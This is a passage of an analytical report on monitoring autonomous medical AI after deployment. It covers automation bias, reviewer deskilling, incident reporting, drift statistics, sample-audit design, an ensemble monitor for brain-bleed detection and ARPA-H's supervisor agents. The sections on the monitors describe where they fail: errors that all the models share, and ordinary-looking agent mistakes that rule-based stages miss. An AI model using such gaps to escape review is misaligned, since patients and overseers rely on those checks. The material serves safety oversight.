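Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a $10 cost per radiologist reading. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost everything alone if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss costs vastly more, radiologists should take part in only about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. In the cases an autonomous system would rule out, where the AI was most confident that a finding was absent, the AI did better alone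 than radiologists who could see its output.

The calculation covers one finding at a time and an algorithm published in 2019. It also describes an average, although 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Training might raise that share.

A follow-up, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), tested similar rules on a different task, in which 1,501 members of the public judged whether statements were true with help from GPT-4o. Where the model was completely uncertain, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the model. Where it was confident, people would have done better by following it. The best rule was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's assessment of those uncertain cases had almost no benefit.

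The participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. If clinicians do the same, they will spend the least time on the cases the AI confidently clears, which is where any remaining misses would be. People also have less to add as models improve. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would barely beat full automation. Fact-checking by the public is very different from medical diagnosis, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

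### When a language model gives doctors wrong advice

Written advice can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and they could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the six cases.

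The physicians who received the errors averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy in those cases was about 23 points lower. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it cannot show whether training helped. But 20 hours of training and the freedom to reject advice were not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy.

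Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a trial of GPT-4, now an old model, physicians with access to it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. If physicians like these reviewed the model's answers, they might well replace some good ones with worse ones.

Results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers checked whether specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received its help from those of doctors who had not. The doctors seem to have kept to their own judgement, but this analysis did not test whether they would notice a serious error.

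### Does a reviewer's skill fade?

Reviewers who seldom read cases without AI may gradually get worse at catching its mistakes. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared how often the doctors found an adenoma in procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

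The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a relative drop of about a fifth. With the same relative drop, a reviewer who had caught 50% of the AI's mistakes would catch about 40%.

Sánchez, who found no other direct evidence of this kind, calls the result an early signal. The study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so differences between patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. The AI may still be worth having, because in a separate randomised trial doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with such a system and 40.4% without it.

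The risk may be greater for clinicians who review an autonomous system's results. The Polish doctors still performed every procedure themselves, but a reviewer who always sees the AI's answer first gets no practice at reading cases alone. Sánchez proposes regularly testing how well clinicians perform without AI, although nobody has yet shown that such tests make care safer.

### Conditions under which full review adds safety

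The case for full review depends on whether an AI with a reviewer does better than the AI alone. Two studies in which AI helped radiologists do not test this, because they compare radiologists who have AI with radiologists who do not. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and drew their attention to suspicious areas. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study in *Radiology* in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

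A reviewer is most likely to improve on the AI when they have information the AI lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if they don't. A reviewer who sees only the image the AI analysed lacks this advantage. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) offers a statistical method for finding groups of cases in which clinicians' judgement adds information, and a hospital could concentrate review on those cases.

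Some errors are also easy for any clinician to spot. In a 2025 debate that Carey describes in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, the radiologist Warren Gefter mentioned an AI report that found an artificial hip on a chest X-ray. He argued that people and AI make different mistakes and can compensate for each other. His opponent, Saurabh Jha, compared a chest X-ray to an automated blood count, which no pathologist re-checks. Gefter's argument is strongest for absurd statements in written reports, which are easier to notice than a missed lesion in an otherwise ordinary all-clear.

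Clinicians who read a case before seeing the AI's answer avoid much of the automation bias. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists in the MASAI trial first read each mammogram without the AI's marks and then looked at the marks. But reading every case independently would save no clinician time, and someone must also settle disagreements between the clinician and the AI. Sossavi and colleagues cite the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cases needing arbitration by 38%.

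A cheaper measure is to tell reviewers whether the first reader was an AI or a person. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, reviewers corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew this and 13.6% when they didn't.

Whether the review does more good than harm also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless reversal. If *m* is the AI's miss rate among ruled-out cases, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, review does more good than harm when

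harm of a miss ÷ harm of a needless reversal > f(1 − m) ÷ (c·m)

| Situation | m | c | f | A miss must be worse by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 100 |
| Sossavi and colleagues' reviewers | 0.1% | 38% | 5.5% | 143 |
| Catch rate of Taib and colleagues' readers without AI | 0.1% | 71% | 5% | 70 |
| An AI that misses ten times as much | 1% | 50% | 5% | 10 |

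A missed melanoma may well be more than 100 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, but a missed slow-growing skin cancer probably is not. The calculation leaves out the reviewer's time, and including it would make full review harder to justify. The AI's miss rate matters most, so full review is easiest to justify when that rate is high or unknown, as with a new product or a group of patients on whom the AI hasn't been properly tested.

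Reviewers who also check flagged cases may dismiss correct warnings. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, reviewers caught 20 cancers but dismissed 13 others, which cancelled out most of the gain. A clinic can prevent such losses by letting reviewers add a referral but not cancel one, though it then has to follow up all the AI's false alarms.

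## What can surveillance detect without anyone re-reading cases?

A clinic that stops re-reading every case still has to notice if its AI starts missing too much disease. It can look for signs of this in four sources of information without having a clinician re-read the cases.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Delay | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | Harms and faults that someone connects with the device | Descriptions of single events | Months or years | Misses that nobody traces back to the AI |
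| Outcome linkage | Ruled-out patients, matched to later diagnoses | A count of misses | Six months to several years | Patients diagnosed elsewhere or never |
| Input and output tracking | Image quality, scores, share ruled out | A signal that something has changed | Hours to weeks | Errors that leave these figures unchanged |
| A second AI | The same cases | A list of doubtful results | Seconds or minutes | Errors that both systems make |

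### Incident reports

In the United States, device makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE. A disease that an AI missed seldom appears there. The clinic has told the patient that all is well, so nobody is looking for a problem, and when symptoms appear months or years later, the patient may go to a different clinic. A doctor at that clinic has to diagnose the disease, learn that an AI had ruled it out, conclude that it was already visible at the time and tell the maker. The maker then has to decide that the case is reportable.

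If each of these five steps happens half the time, the 64 misses among 10,000 patients in the eye-screening example would lead to an average of two reports. If the software got worse and missed 128 patients, the maker could expect four. But even if the software hadn't changed, four or more reports would arrive by chance about one time in seven, so even a doubling of the miss rate would be hard to notice.

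A miss may not count as a malfunction either. LumineticsCore detected 87% of diseased patients in its trial, so some misses are normal even when it works as designed. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is plainly wrong about the group, but no single prediction is a malfunction, and doctors and makers report problems one patient at a time.

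They also describe a missed diagnosis that did get reported. In January 2019, a hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a heart analysis service. Doctors discovered the error because the patient later had serious chest pain and was given a CT scan. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports for devices approved from 2010 to 2023. A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 of them and a home blood-glucose monitor for 275. Neither reads medical images. The four most-reported product types account for only 82% of reports in the paper's own table, so its statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% can't be right. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Two described deaths, but the text of neither report gave a reason to blame the device.

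Many reports are too incomplete to investigate. All of them omitted the event's location, 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Without a location and date, an analyst cannot tell whether a fault is concentrated at one hospital or began after an update.

Another count of reports to the FDA was much lower. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found 489 adverse events on 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Part of the gap may come from the search method. Regulators' databases have no code for AI, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out, so researchers have to search by device name and sort the results by hand.

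Even a complete count would not give a rate, because the database does not record how often each device was used. A device may have many reports because it is faulty, because it is widely used, or because its manufacturer is unusually diligent about reporting.

Harmful outputs can also be common while reports of harm are rare. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes 16 Kenyan clinics where reviewers judged that a language model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations. A later trial with 9,691 patients recorded no serious adverse events that investigators attributed to the AI. Clinicians may have corrected the bad advice, or the harm may have been too mild or too slow to appear within the trial's 14 days, and an incident database would have shown little in either case.

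Recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a product, are better evidence of a real fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Makers began 43.4% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

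Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. They also searched MAUDE and makers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, eight had been recalled. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, so about half had no public warning. The entries for the other 21 were not necessarily early warnings, since a maker may issue a safety notice as part of a recall.

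### Matching ruled-out patients to later diagnoses

Outcome linkage means taking the list of patients the AI cleared and looking for them in a cancer registry, laboratory results or records of later visits. It does not need a complaint to start it. The MASAI trial's count of interval cancers used this method and took two years.

Skin Analytics described such a scheme for DERM in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), a paper by three of its employees and three of its clinical advisers. Before a hospital starts using DERM, it agrees with the company what will count as a cancer (a diagnosis confirmed by examining tissue under a microscope) and how the company will get the laboratory reports. Once the service is running, staff search for patients who come back with the same lesion. If a patient returns within six months of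 discharge and the lesion proves to be cancer, it counts as a miss.

Three dermatologists and an AI expert then examine the photographs and laboratory report for each miss. They decide whether the lesion was unsuitable for DERM, there was a technical fault, the cancer looked unusual or the AI simply got it wrong. They also judge whether the cancer was already there at the first visit, since some develop later. The findings go into a risk register, and the company sends hospitals a performance report every quarter.

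The paper applies the scheme to hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. DERM ruled out 3,344 cases, and second readers overrode 1,317 of them, which left 2,027 discharged patients. None of those patients had come back with a cancer, and the paper reports the service's sensitivity as "100% to date".

Even if every patient with a missed cancer had returned, finding no cancers among 2,027 patients means the true rate could still be as high as one in 680. If only half had returned, it could be as high as one in 340. The result also describes DERM and the second readers together. Among the 1,561 cases that the first of two software versions ruled out, second readers' overrides led to the discovery of 12 cancers, or one in 130. They led to none among the 1,783 cases that the newer version ruled out. The second read took place within 48 hours. Without it, the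 hospitals would have had to wait for those 12 patients to notice a change and come back.

Six months is also a short window. The search found four lesions from before July 2021 that patients had brought to the Birmingham service twice and that proved to be cancer the second time. Two were melanomas. DERM had not ruled out any of the four, so it did not miss these cancers. But only one of the patients had returned within six months, so a scheme with that limit would have overlooked the other three.

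A hospital can lose track of patients who move house, pay for a private dermatologist or go to another hospital, and the paper raises the question of whether patients will always return by the same route. Matching records with a national cancer registry would identify many of those diagnosed elsewhere, but it would require permission. Missing details also limit what a hospital can learn about the patients it does find. In Birmingham, staff had not recorded skin type for 63% of the lesions in the analysis of the first version, so the hospital could not reliably compare DERM's accuracy across skin types.

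Software also changes faster than outcomes become known. The first version of DERM in the paper was in use for about nine months. Following its last patients for two years, as MASAI did, would not have given a miss rate until April 2024, two years after the newer version replaced it. Updates are also common in radiology, where 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices had received software updates, according to an analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin.

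Another difficulty with linkage in eye screening is that a ruled-out patient's next yearly test uses the same software, which may miss the same disease again. A later diagnosis is useful for linkage only if it comes from an eye specialist or some other independent examination.

### Tracking what goes into the AI and what comes out

Tracking is much faster because the clinic already has the data: how many images are unreadable, what share of cases the AI rules out, how its scores are distributed, and which site and device each image came from. Some failures are obvious within hours. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes an overloaded processor that stopped the AI for 14 days, during which the hospital took 3,610 X-rays. A count of results per hour would reveal such a failure. Routine checks of DERM's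 images similarly found that staff had taken a few with an unapproved lens.

Detecting gradual changes requires a statistic, commonly the population stability index (PSI), which compares recent scores with those from a reference period. The clinic divides the scores into bands. For each band, *q* is the share of reference-period cases that fall in it, and *p* is the share of recent cases that do.

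PSI = sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

The index is zero if nothing has changed. By a common convention, values below 0.1 count as small and values above 0.25 as large. Suppose five equally busy clinics share an AI, and one of them buys a new camera that raises its scores:

| Score band | Reference period | Clinic with the new camera | All five clinics together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
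| Low | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Middle | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| High | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| PSI | | 0.43 | 0.02 |

For the clinic with the new camera, the three bands contribute 0.17, 0.04 and 0.22 to the index. This large change almost disappears in the combined figures, so each site and device has to be tracked separately. At small sites, however, the index also moves by chance because there are few cases.

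A high index shows that something has changed, but not whether the AI has become less accurate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) and a review of detection methods distinguish three kinds of change, and tracking works differently for each. The first paper defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs but not in their relationship to disease. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same image changes, for instance because a new guideline calls for referral at an earlier stage of disease. Input tracking cannot detect concept drift if the images themselves stay the same.

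Experiments confirm that large input changes can be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a model that looks for tumours in tissue images. The new images differed greatly from the reference set, but the model still gave clearly different scores to normal and cancerous tissue, and its accuracy hardly changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detection on chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived, and on artificial changes to the data. It found that accuracy was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted, and that detecting drift depended heavily on the number of cases.

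*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, explains how this happens. An image can change in ways that the classifier ignores, such as a different border or brightness, and a sensitive test will raise a needless alarm. It is more dangerous when accuracy falls for one group of patients, which can happen while overall scores stay almost the same.

The eye-screening example shows how little we can learn about misses from these figures. The first row below is the original example of 10,000 patients at 5% prevalence, and each other row changes one thing.

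| What changes | Patients flagged | Share of flagged patients who have the disease | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 13.2% | 33% | 64 |
| Prevalence rises to 15% | 21.0% | 62% | 192 |
| Specificity falls to 82.5% | 21.0% | 21% | 64 |
| Prevalence falls to 3.3% | 11.9% | 24% | 42 |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 11.8% | 25% | 200 |

A rise in flagged patients to 21% could mean more disease or more false alarms. Specialists examine flagged patients anyway, so the clinic can follow up on their findings to tell which. This follow-up can reveal serious problems like the one Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, in which a model used across the US veterans' health system had false positives that increased over time.

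But follow-up of flagged patients does not reveal a fall in sensitivity. The last two rows have almost the same share of patients flagged and almost the same share of flagged patients with disease, although the software misses 42 patients in one case and 200 in the other. A clinic could easily conclude from these figures that its patients had become slightly healthier. The PSI would not help either, because it is only about 0.002 between the first and last rows. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to find out how many ruled-out patients have the disease.

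### Estimating accuracy from the AI's own confidence

Some methods try to estimate accuracy without any diagnoses. The simplest uses the probability of disease that the AI assigns to each patient. If 1,000 ruled-out patients have an average probability of 0.5%, the expected number of misses is five. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about five in every 1,000 such patients have the disease. They must also stay calibrated when conditions change.

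*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* cites a method by Garg and colleagues that has a weaker requirement. The probabilities need not be calibrated, but a given level of confidence must still go with about the same accuracy as before. Suppose an AI was right in 95% of a set of cases with known diagnoses, and its confidence was above 0.8 in 95% of them. The method uses 0.8 as the threshold, so if only 90% of next month's cases are above it, the estimated accuracy is 90%.

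The pathology study proposes something similar, a "Confidence-based Degradation Index" that compares the model's confidence on new images with its confidence on a reference set. A fall in confidence suggests that accuracy may have dropped, but the index doesn't estimate the miss rate.

All three methods fail when the AI makes wrong predictions with high confidence. If a dirty lens hides small bleeds in the retina, the software may assign those patients a very low probability of disease. The estimated number of misses would then fall while the real number rose. These methods are better at detecting images that make the AI's predictions uncertain than images in which the AI can no longer detect disease.

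### A second model as monitor

Another approach is to give the same case to other models and see whether they agree. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built such a monitor at Stanford for a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The product is FDA-cleared, and the monitor needs no access to its inner workings. It works in four steps:

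1. The researchers train five neural networks of different designs to detect bleeding, using 18,370 scans from a public collection.
2. Each new scan goes to the product and to all five networks, and each network gives a yes or no.
3. The monitor counts how many of the five agree with the product.
4. If too few agree, it marks the result as low-confidence and a radiologist reviews the scan.

The monitor flags a case for review if the product reports a bleed and no more than two of the five networks agree with it, or if the product reports no bleed and all five disagree. When all five agree with the product, the monitor assigns extra confidence to the answer.

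Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The product missed 532 of these bleeds and raised 60 false alarms. All five networks agreed with the product in 1,479 cases where it was right and 138 where it was wrong.

The monitor was better at catching false alarms than misses. At a prevalence of 5%, close to that among outpatients, review of the low-confidence cases would improve the accuracy of the product's positive results by 38%, but that of its negative results by only 0.41%. An autonomous system needs the opposite, because flagged patients see a clinician anyway. (Both figures assume that the radiologist is always right.)

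The published figures also give a rough estimate of the workload. Among 10,000 scans that the product marks as clear at this prevalence, about 220 would contain a bleed. The monitor would send about 180 scans for review, and about 40 of them would show a bleed. A radiologist would find one bleed in every four or five scans, compared with one in every 46 under full review, but four-fifths of the bleeds the product missed would go undetected.

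Fang and colleagues consider the alerts on negative results worthwhile only at a prevalence of 30%, because at lower prevalence the share of false alarms roughly equals or exceeds the gain in accuracy. Comparing them this way gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a missed brain bleed. Three or four unnecessary reviews for each bleed found seem a small burden, especially as DERM's second readers re-read about 300 cases for each cancer. A hospital could also lower the threshold and review a scan when only three or four networks disagree, which would catch more misses but raise more false alarms.

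No threshold can catch a miss on which all the models agree. Fang and colleagues note that this affected only 4% of scans, but the share of misses matters more here. All five networks agreed with the product on 117 of the 532 bleeds it missed, or 22%. If their errors had been independent of the product's and of each other's, each network would have had to miss about 74% of bleeds to reach that figure. More likely, the same faint bleeds were hard for all of them, just as clinicians and AI often miss the same disease.

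Similar training data can add to the overlap. The maker does not disclose the product's training data, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out that the product had learned from the same public scans as their networks. Agreement is still useful evidence, though not proof, that a scan is clear. At 5% prevalence, about one in 110 scans that the product and all five networks called clear would contain a bleed, compared with one in 46 for the product alone.

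*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* shows that a study can also fail to detect misses shared by all its readers. Two radiologists and three commercial products assessed 3,902 emergency brain scans. All five judged 3,517 scans negative, and the researchers examined only the other 385, of which 176 showed a bleed. Both radiologists missed eight bleeds that were each found by at least one product, so adding different readers helped. But a bleed missed by all five would be among the 3,517 and would count as a correct all-clear.

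The Stanford monitor has practical limits too. Every new task needs its own networks and labelled images. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), reports that the monitor's performance varied with patients' sex, age and race, probably because some groups were under-represented in the training data. The brief also suggests using the monitor to follow a product over time. Falling agreement could reveal drift within days, but it could equally mean that the monitor's networks were performing poorly on images from new scanners.

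### AI agents that supervise other agents

A vote between models suits a yes-or-no question but is harder to apply to an AI that talks with patients and changes their treatment over several months. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, is paying for a different kind of monitor under ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Hughes (2026) reported the awards in September in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*.

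Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are building AI agents for people with heart failure. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the agents should be able to adjust medication, appointments, diet and exercise on their own. Stanford is building a supervisor to monitor them once they are in use. It will check their recommendations in three stages, each needing more computing power than the last. The first filters for outliers and the second applies fixed rules. In the third, an AI agent researches the recommendation and gives a verdict on each claim, with reasons that people can inspect.

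Fixed rules suit this work better than they suit images. If an agent raises a dose above the permitted maximum or combines two drugs that interact, a rule can catch the mistake before the patient takes anything. Rules could also do this for Doctronic's prescription renewals. No such rule exists for a melanoma that looks like a harmless mole. Updoc, one of the ADVOCATE teams, is also building rules into its agent, so that it checks every proposed action against approved protocols before carrying it out.

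Mistakes that look ordinary will be harder to catch. An agent might accept a patient's account of mild breathlessness when further questions would have revealed a worsening heart condition, and then recommend a normal dose. The recommendation is not an outlier and breaks no rule, so the third stage will miss it if it examines only cases flagged by the first two. If it examines every case, it will cost more and may still overlook the missing questions, particularly if it uses a language model similar to the agent's.

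The programme has no results yet. The companies have 24 months from the award of their contracts to apply for FDA authorisation, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme independently. The laboratory could test the supervisor by planting known errors in the agents' recommendations, including errors that look plausible, and counting how many the supervisor finds.

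## How does a sample audit work, and how many cases must it read?

A sample audit includes ruled-out cases, so it can show what tracking cannot, such as whether eye-screening software is missing 42 patients or 200. But misses are rare, so even a sample of several thousand cases may contain only a few.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of ruled-out cases has seven steps:

1. The clinic defines the error it wants to count.
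2. It draws a sample in which every ruled-out case has a known chance of selection.
3. Clinicians read the sampled cases without seeing the AI's answer.
4. Where a reader disagrees with the AI, an expert panel or a further test settles who was right.
5. Specialists examine each confirmed miss and classify its cause.
6. Analysts compare error rates between groups of patients, sites and devices.
7. The clinic acts on the results, using limits it set in advance.

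The definition of an error affects how many cases a skin clinic must read. Nearly half of the 101 missed cancers in the company's data on DERM were slow-growing basal cell carcinomas. A clinic that counts only missed cancers that can spread as errors gets a more useful figure, but it has about half as many errors to count, so it must read about twice as many cases for the same precision.

Blind reading matters because readers catch fewer of the AI's misses when they can see its output. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, they caught 71% without seeing the output and 39% when they saw it. Readers will also expect every patient to be healthy if they know that the audit contains only ruled-out cases. To avoid this, the clinic can mix in flagged cases and cases with known disease. Including 300 cases with known disease would also let the clinic measure the readers' own detection rate to within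 about five percentage points. Some of these 300 should be misses from earlier audits, because disease that the AI missed is often harder for people to see too.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard, but also accepts a radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. Its example protocol is for AI that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and it has two versions. The simple version reviews only the X-rays that the AI flagged, so it can reveal false alarms but not misses. The in-depth version compares the AI's results with radiologists' reports and has experts settle the disagreements. This reveals misses too, but only because a radiologist reports every X-ray anyway. A hospital that leaves X-rays unread has no reports to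 compare with the AI's results, so it must pay for extra readings.

The guidance tells hospitals to set their own sample size in proportion to clinical risk and workload, but gives no method for calculating it.

### What a random 10% sample can detect

Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a year and 1,000 of the patients (1%) have the disease. The AI rules out 60,000 cases and passes 40,000 to clinicians. At a sensitivity of 95%, it misses 50 of the 1,000 patients with the disease, or one in every 1,200 cases it rules out.

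A random 10% audit reads 6,000 of the ruled-out cases and should contain about five misses. If sensitivity falls to 90%, the AI misses 100 patients and the audit should contain about ten. The actual number varies by chance and follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If λ is the expected number of misses, then

probability of exactly k misses = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

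Suppose the hospital investigates whenever the audit finds ten or more missed patients. With five expected, this happens by chance in about 3% of years. If the number of missed patients doubles, so that ten are expected, an audit of 6,000 cases triggers an investigation in only 54% of years. Lowering the threshold to eight raises this to 78%, but false alarms then occur in 13% of years.

These figures assume that readers find every miss in the sample. If they find 71%, the audit should find 3.6 misses in a normal year and 7.1 after the fall. An alarm set at eight misses then goes off falsely in about 3% of years, but the hospital notices the fall only 42% of the time. If readers can see the AI's answers and find only 39% of its misses, the hospital notices the fall 35% of the time, even with an alarm that goes off falsely more often, in 5% of years.

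With perfect readers, a random audit would have to cover about 17,000 cases, or 28% of those ruled out, to detect the fall nine times in ten. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that monitoring should have explicit error rates and a threshold for how large a drop matters clinically. Under that standard, the hospital would have to state that it expects the 10% audit to overlook a doubling of misses 46% of the time, and few hospitals would knowingly choose that design. Most AI products may have no monitoring plan. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

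### When an audit finds no misses

An audit that finds no errors can only put an upper limit on the likely error rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a rule for estimating this limit. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. This is because the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true rate, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 250 cases without an error, the threshold Utah chose for Doctronic's prescription renewals, the true error rate could still be 1.2%.

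In the worked example, a sensitivity of 90% means one miss in every 600 ruled-out cases. By the rule of three, a hospital could exclude a miss rate that high by reading 1,800 cases and finding no misses. But software working at its normal sensitivity of 95% would have a 78% chance of at least one miss in 1,800 cases, so a hospital that required no misses would usually fail it.

A smaller sample is easier to pass but much worse at distinguishing normal software from deteriorated software. With 300 cases, the normal software would have a clean result 78% of the time and the deteriorated software 61%.

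### Reading more of the doubtful cases

Most image-reading AI gives each case a score and rules out those below a threshold. Misses should be more common among cases just below the threshold, because the AI nearly flagged them. Suppose that 80% of the misses are among the 6,000 highest-scoring ruled-out cases. If the hospital reads those 6,000 instead of a random 6,000, it should find 40 misses in a normal year and 80 after the fall in sensitivity. An alarm set at 53 misses would go off falsely in about 3% of normal years and detect the fall more than 99% of the time.

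The 80% figure is an assumption and may be optimistic. In the second Danish chest X-ray study, at the loosest threshold, roughly the top 13% of cleared X-rays by score contained about half of the errors. Even if the top 6,000 cases contained only half of the misses, the hospital would find 25 misses in a normal year and 50 after the fall, and would still notice the change about 99% of the time.

If the hospital read only the 6,000 highest-scoring cases, it could overlook new misses among the other 54,000. For example, a dirty lens might cause fifty new misses with very low scores, which would double the total without setting off an alarm. The hospital also could not estimate the total number of misses, because it would have no information about most of the cases. Every ruled-out case therefore needs some chance of selection.

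A mixed audit could read 2,400 of the 6,000 high-scoring cases and 3,600 of the other 54,000, choosing at random within each group. A high-scoring case then has a 40% chance of selection and any other case a one-in-15 chance. To correct for this imbalance, each miss the readers find counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = 2.5 × misses found among high-scoring cases + 15 × misses found among the others

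On average, readers would find 16 misses in the first group and 0.67 in the second. Applying the weights gives 40 + 10 = 50, the correct total. Without the weights, scaling up from about 17 misses in 6,000 cases would give an estimate of 170 misses a year.

If the 80% assumption holds, this split gives the most precise estimate possible from 6,000 readings. Reading 5,000 high-scoring cases and only 1,000 others would give a slightly less precise estimate than a purely random audit, because each miss found among the others would add 54 to the estimate.

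The table compares the designs, assuming that each reading takes three minutes and that readers find every miss in the cases they read. The last column gives the standard error, the typical gap between the estimated number of misses and the true 50.

| Design | Reading hours | Misses found at 95% sensitivity | Misses found at 90% | Chance of noticing the fall | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
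| Full review of 60,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 100 | Over 99% | 0 |
| Random 6,000 | 300 | 5 | 10 | 54% | 21 |
| Highest-scoring 6,000 | 300 | 40 | 80 | Over 99% | No estimate possible |
| Mixed: 2,400 high-scoring, 3,600 others | 300 | 17 | 33 | 94% | 14 |

The mixed audit can also detect the dirty lens. Fifty new misses among the low-scoring cases would raise the expected number found there from 0.67 to 4. A separate alarm, set to go off when the audit finds three misses among these cases, would detect the increase 76% of the time and go off falsely in about 3% of years.

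Settling disagreements adds some work. If readers wrongly suspect disease in 5% of healthy patients, a panel has to examine about 300 cases in any of the audits and 3,000 under full review. If three experts each spend three minutes per case, the panel's work takes 45 hours for an audit and 450 for full review. Full review would then take about 3,450 hours in total, which is nearly three full-time clinicians on the 1,260-hour year used earlier, while an audit would need just over a quarter of one.

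Full review can help all 50 missed patients, whereas a random audit helps only about five. Reading the 6,000 highest-scoring cases would help 40 of the 50 for a tenth of the work, if the readings happen promptly. The reading is then part of patient care as well as a check on the software, and the hospital has in effect lowered the AI's threshold.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) developed a more general version of this method in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide cases into groups and, within each group, give cases with more suspicious scores a higher chance of selection. Weights again correct for the unequal chances, so the estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, though poor scores make it less precise.

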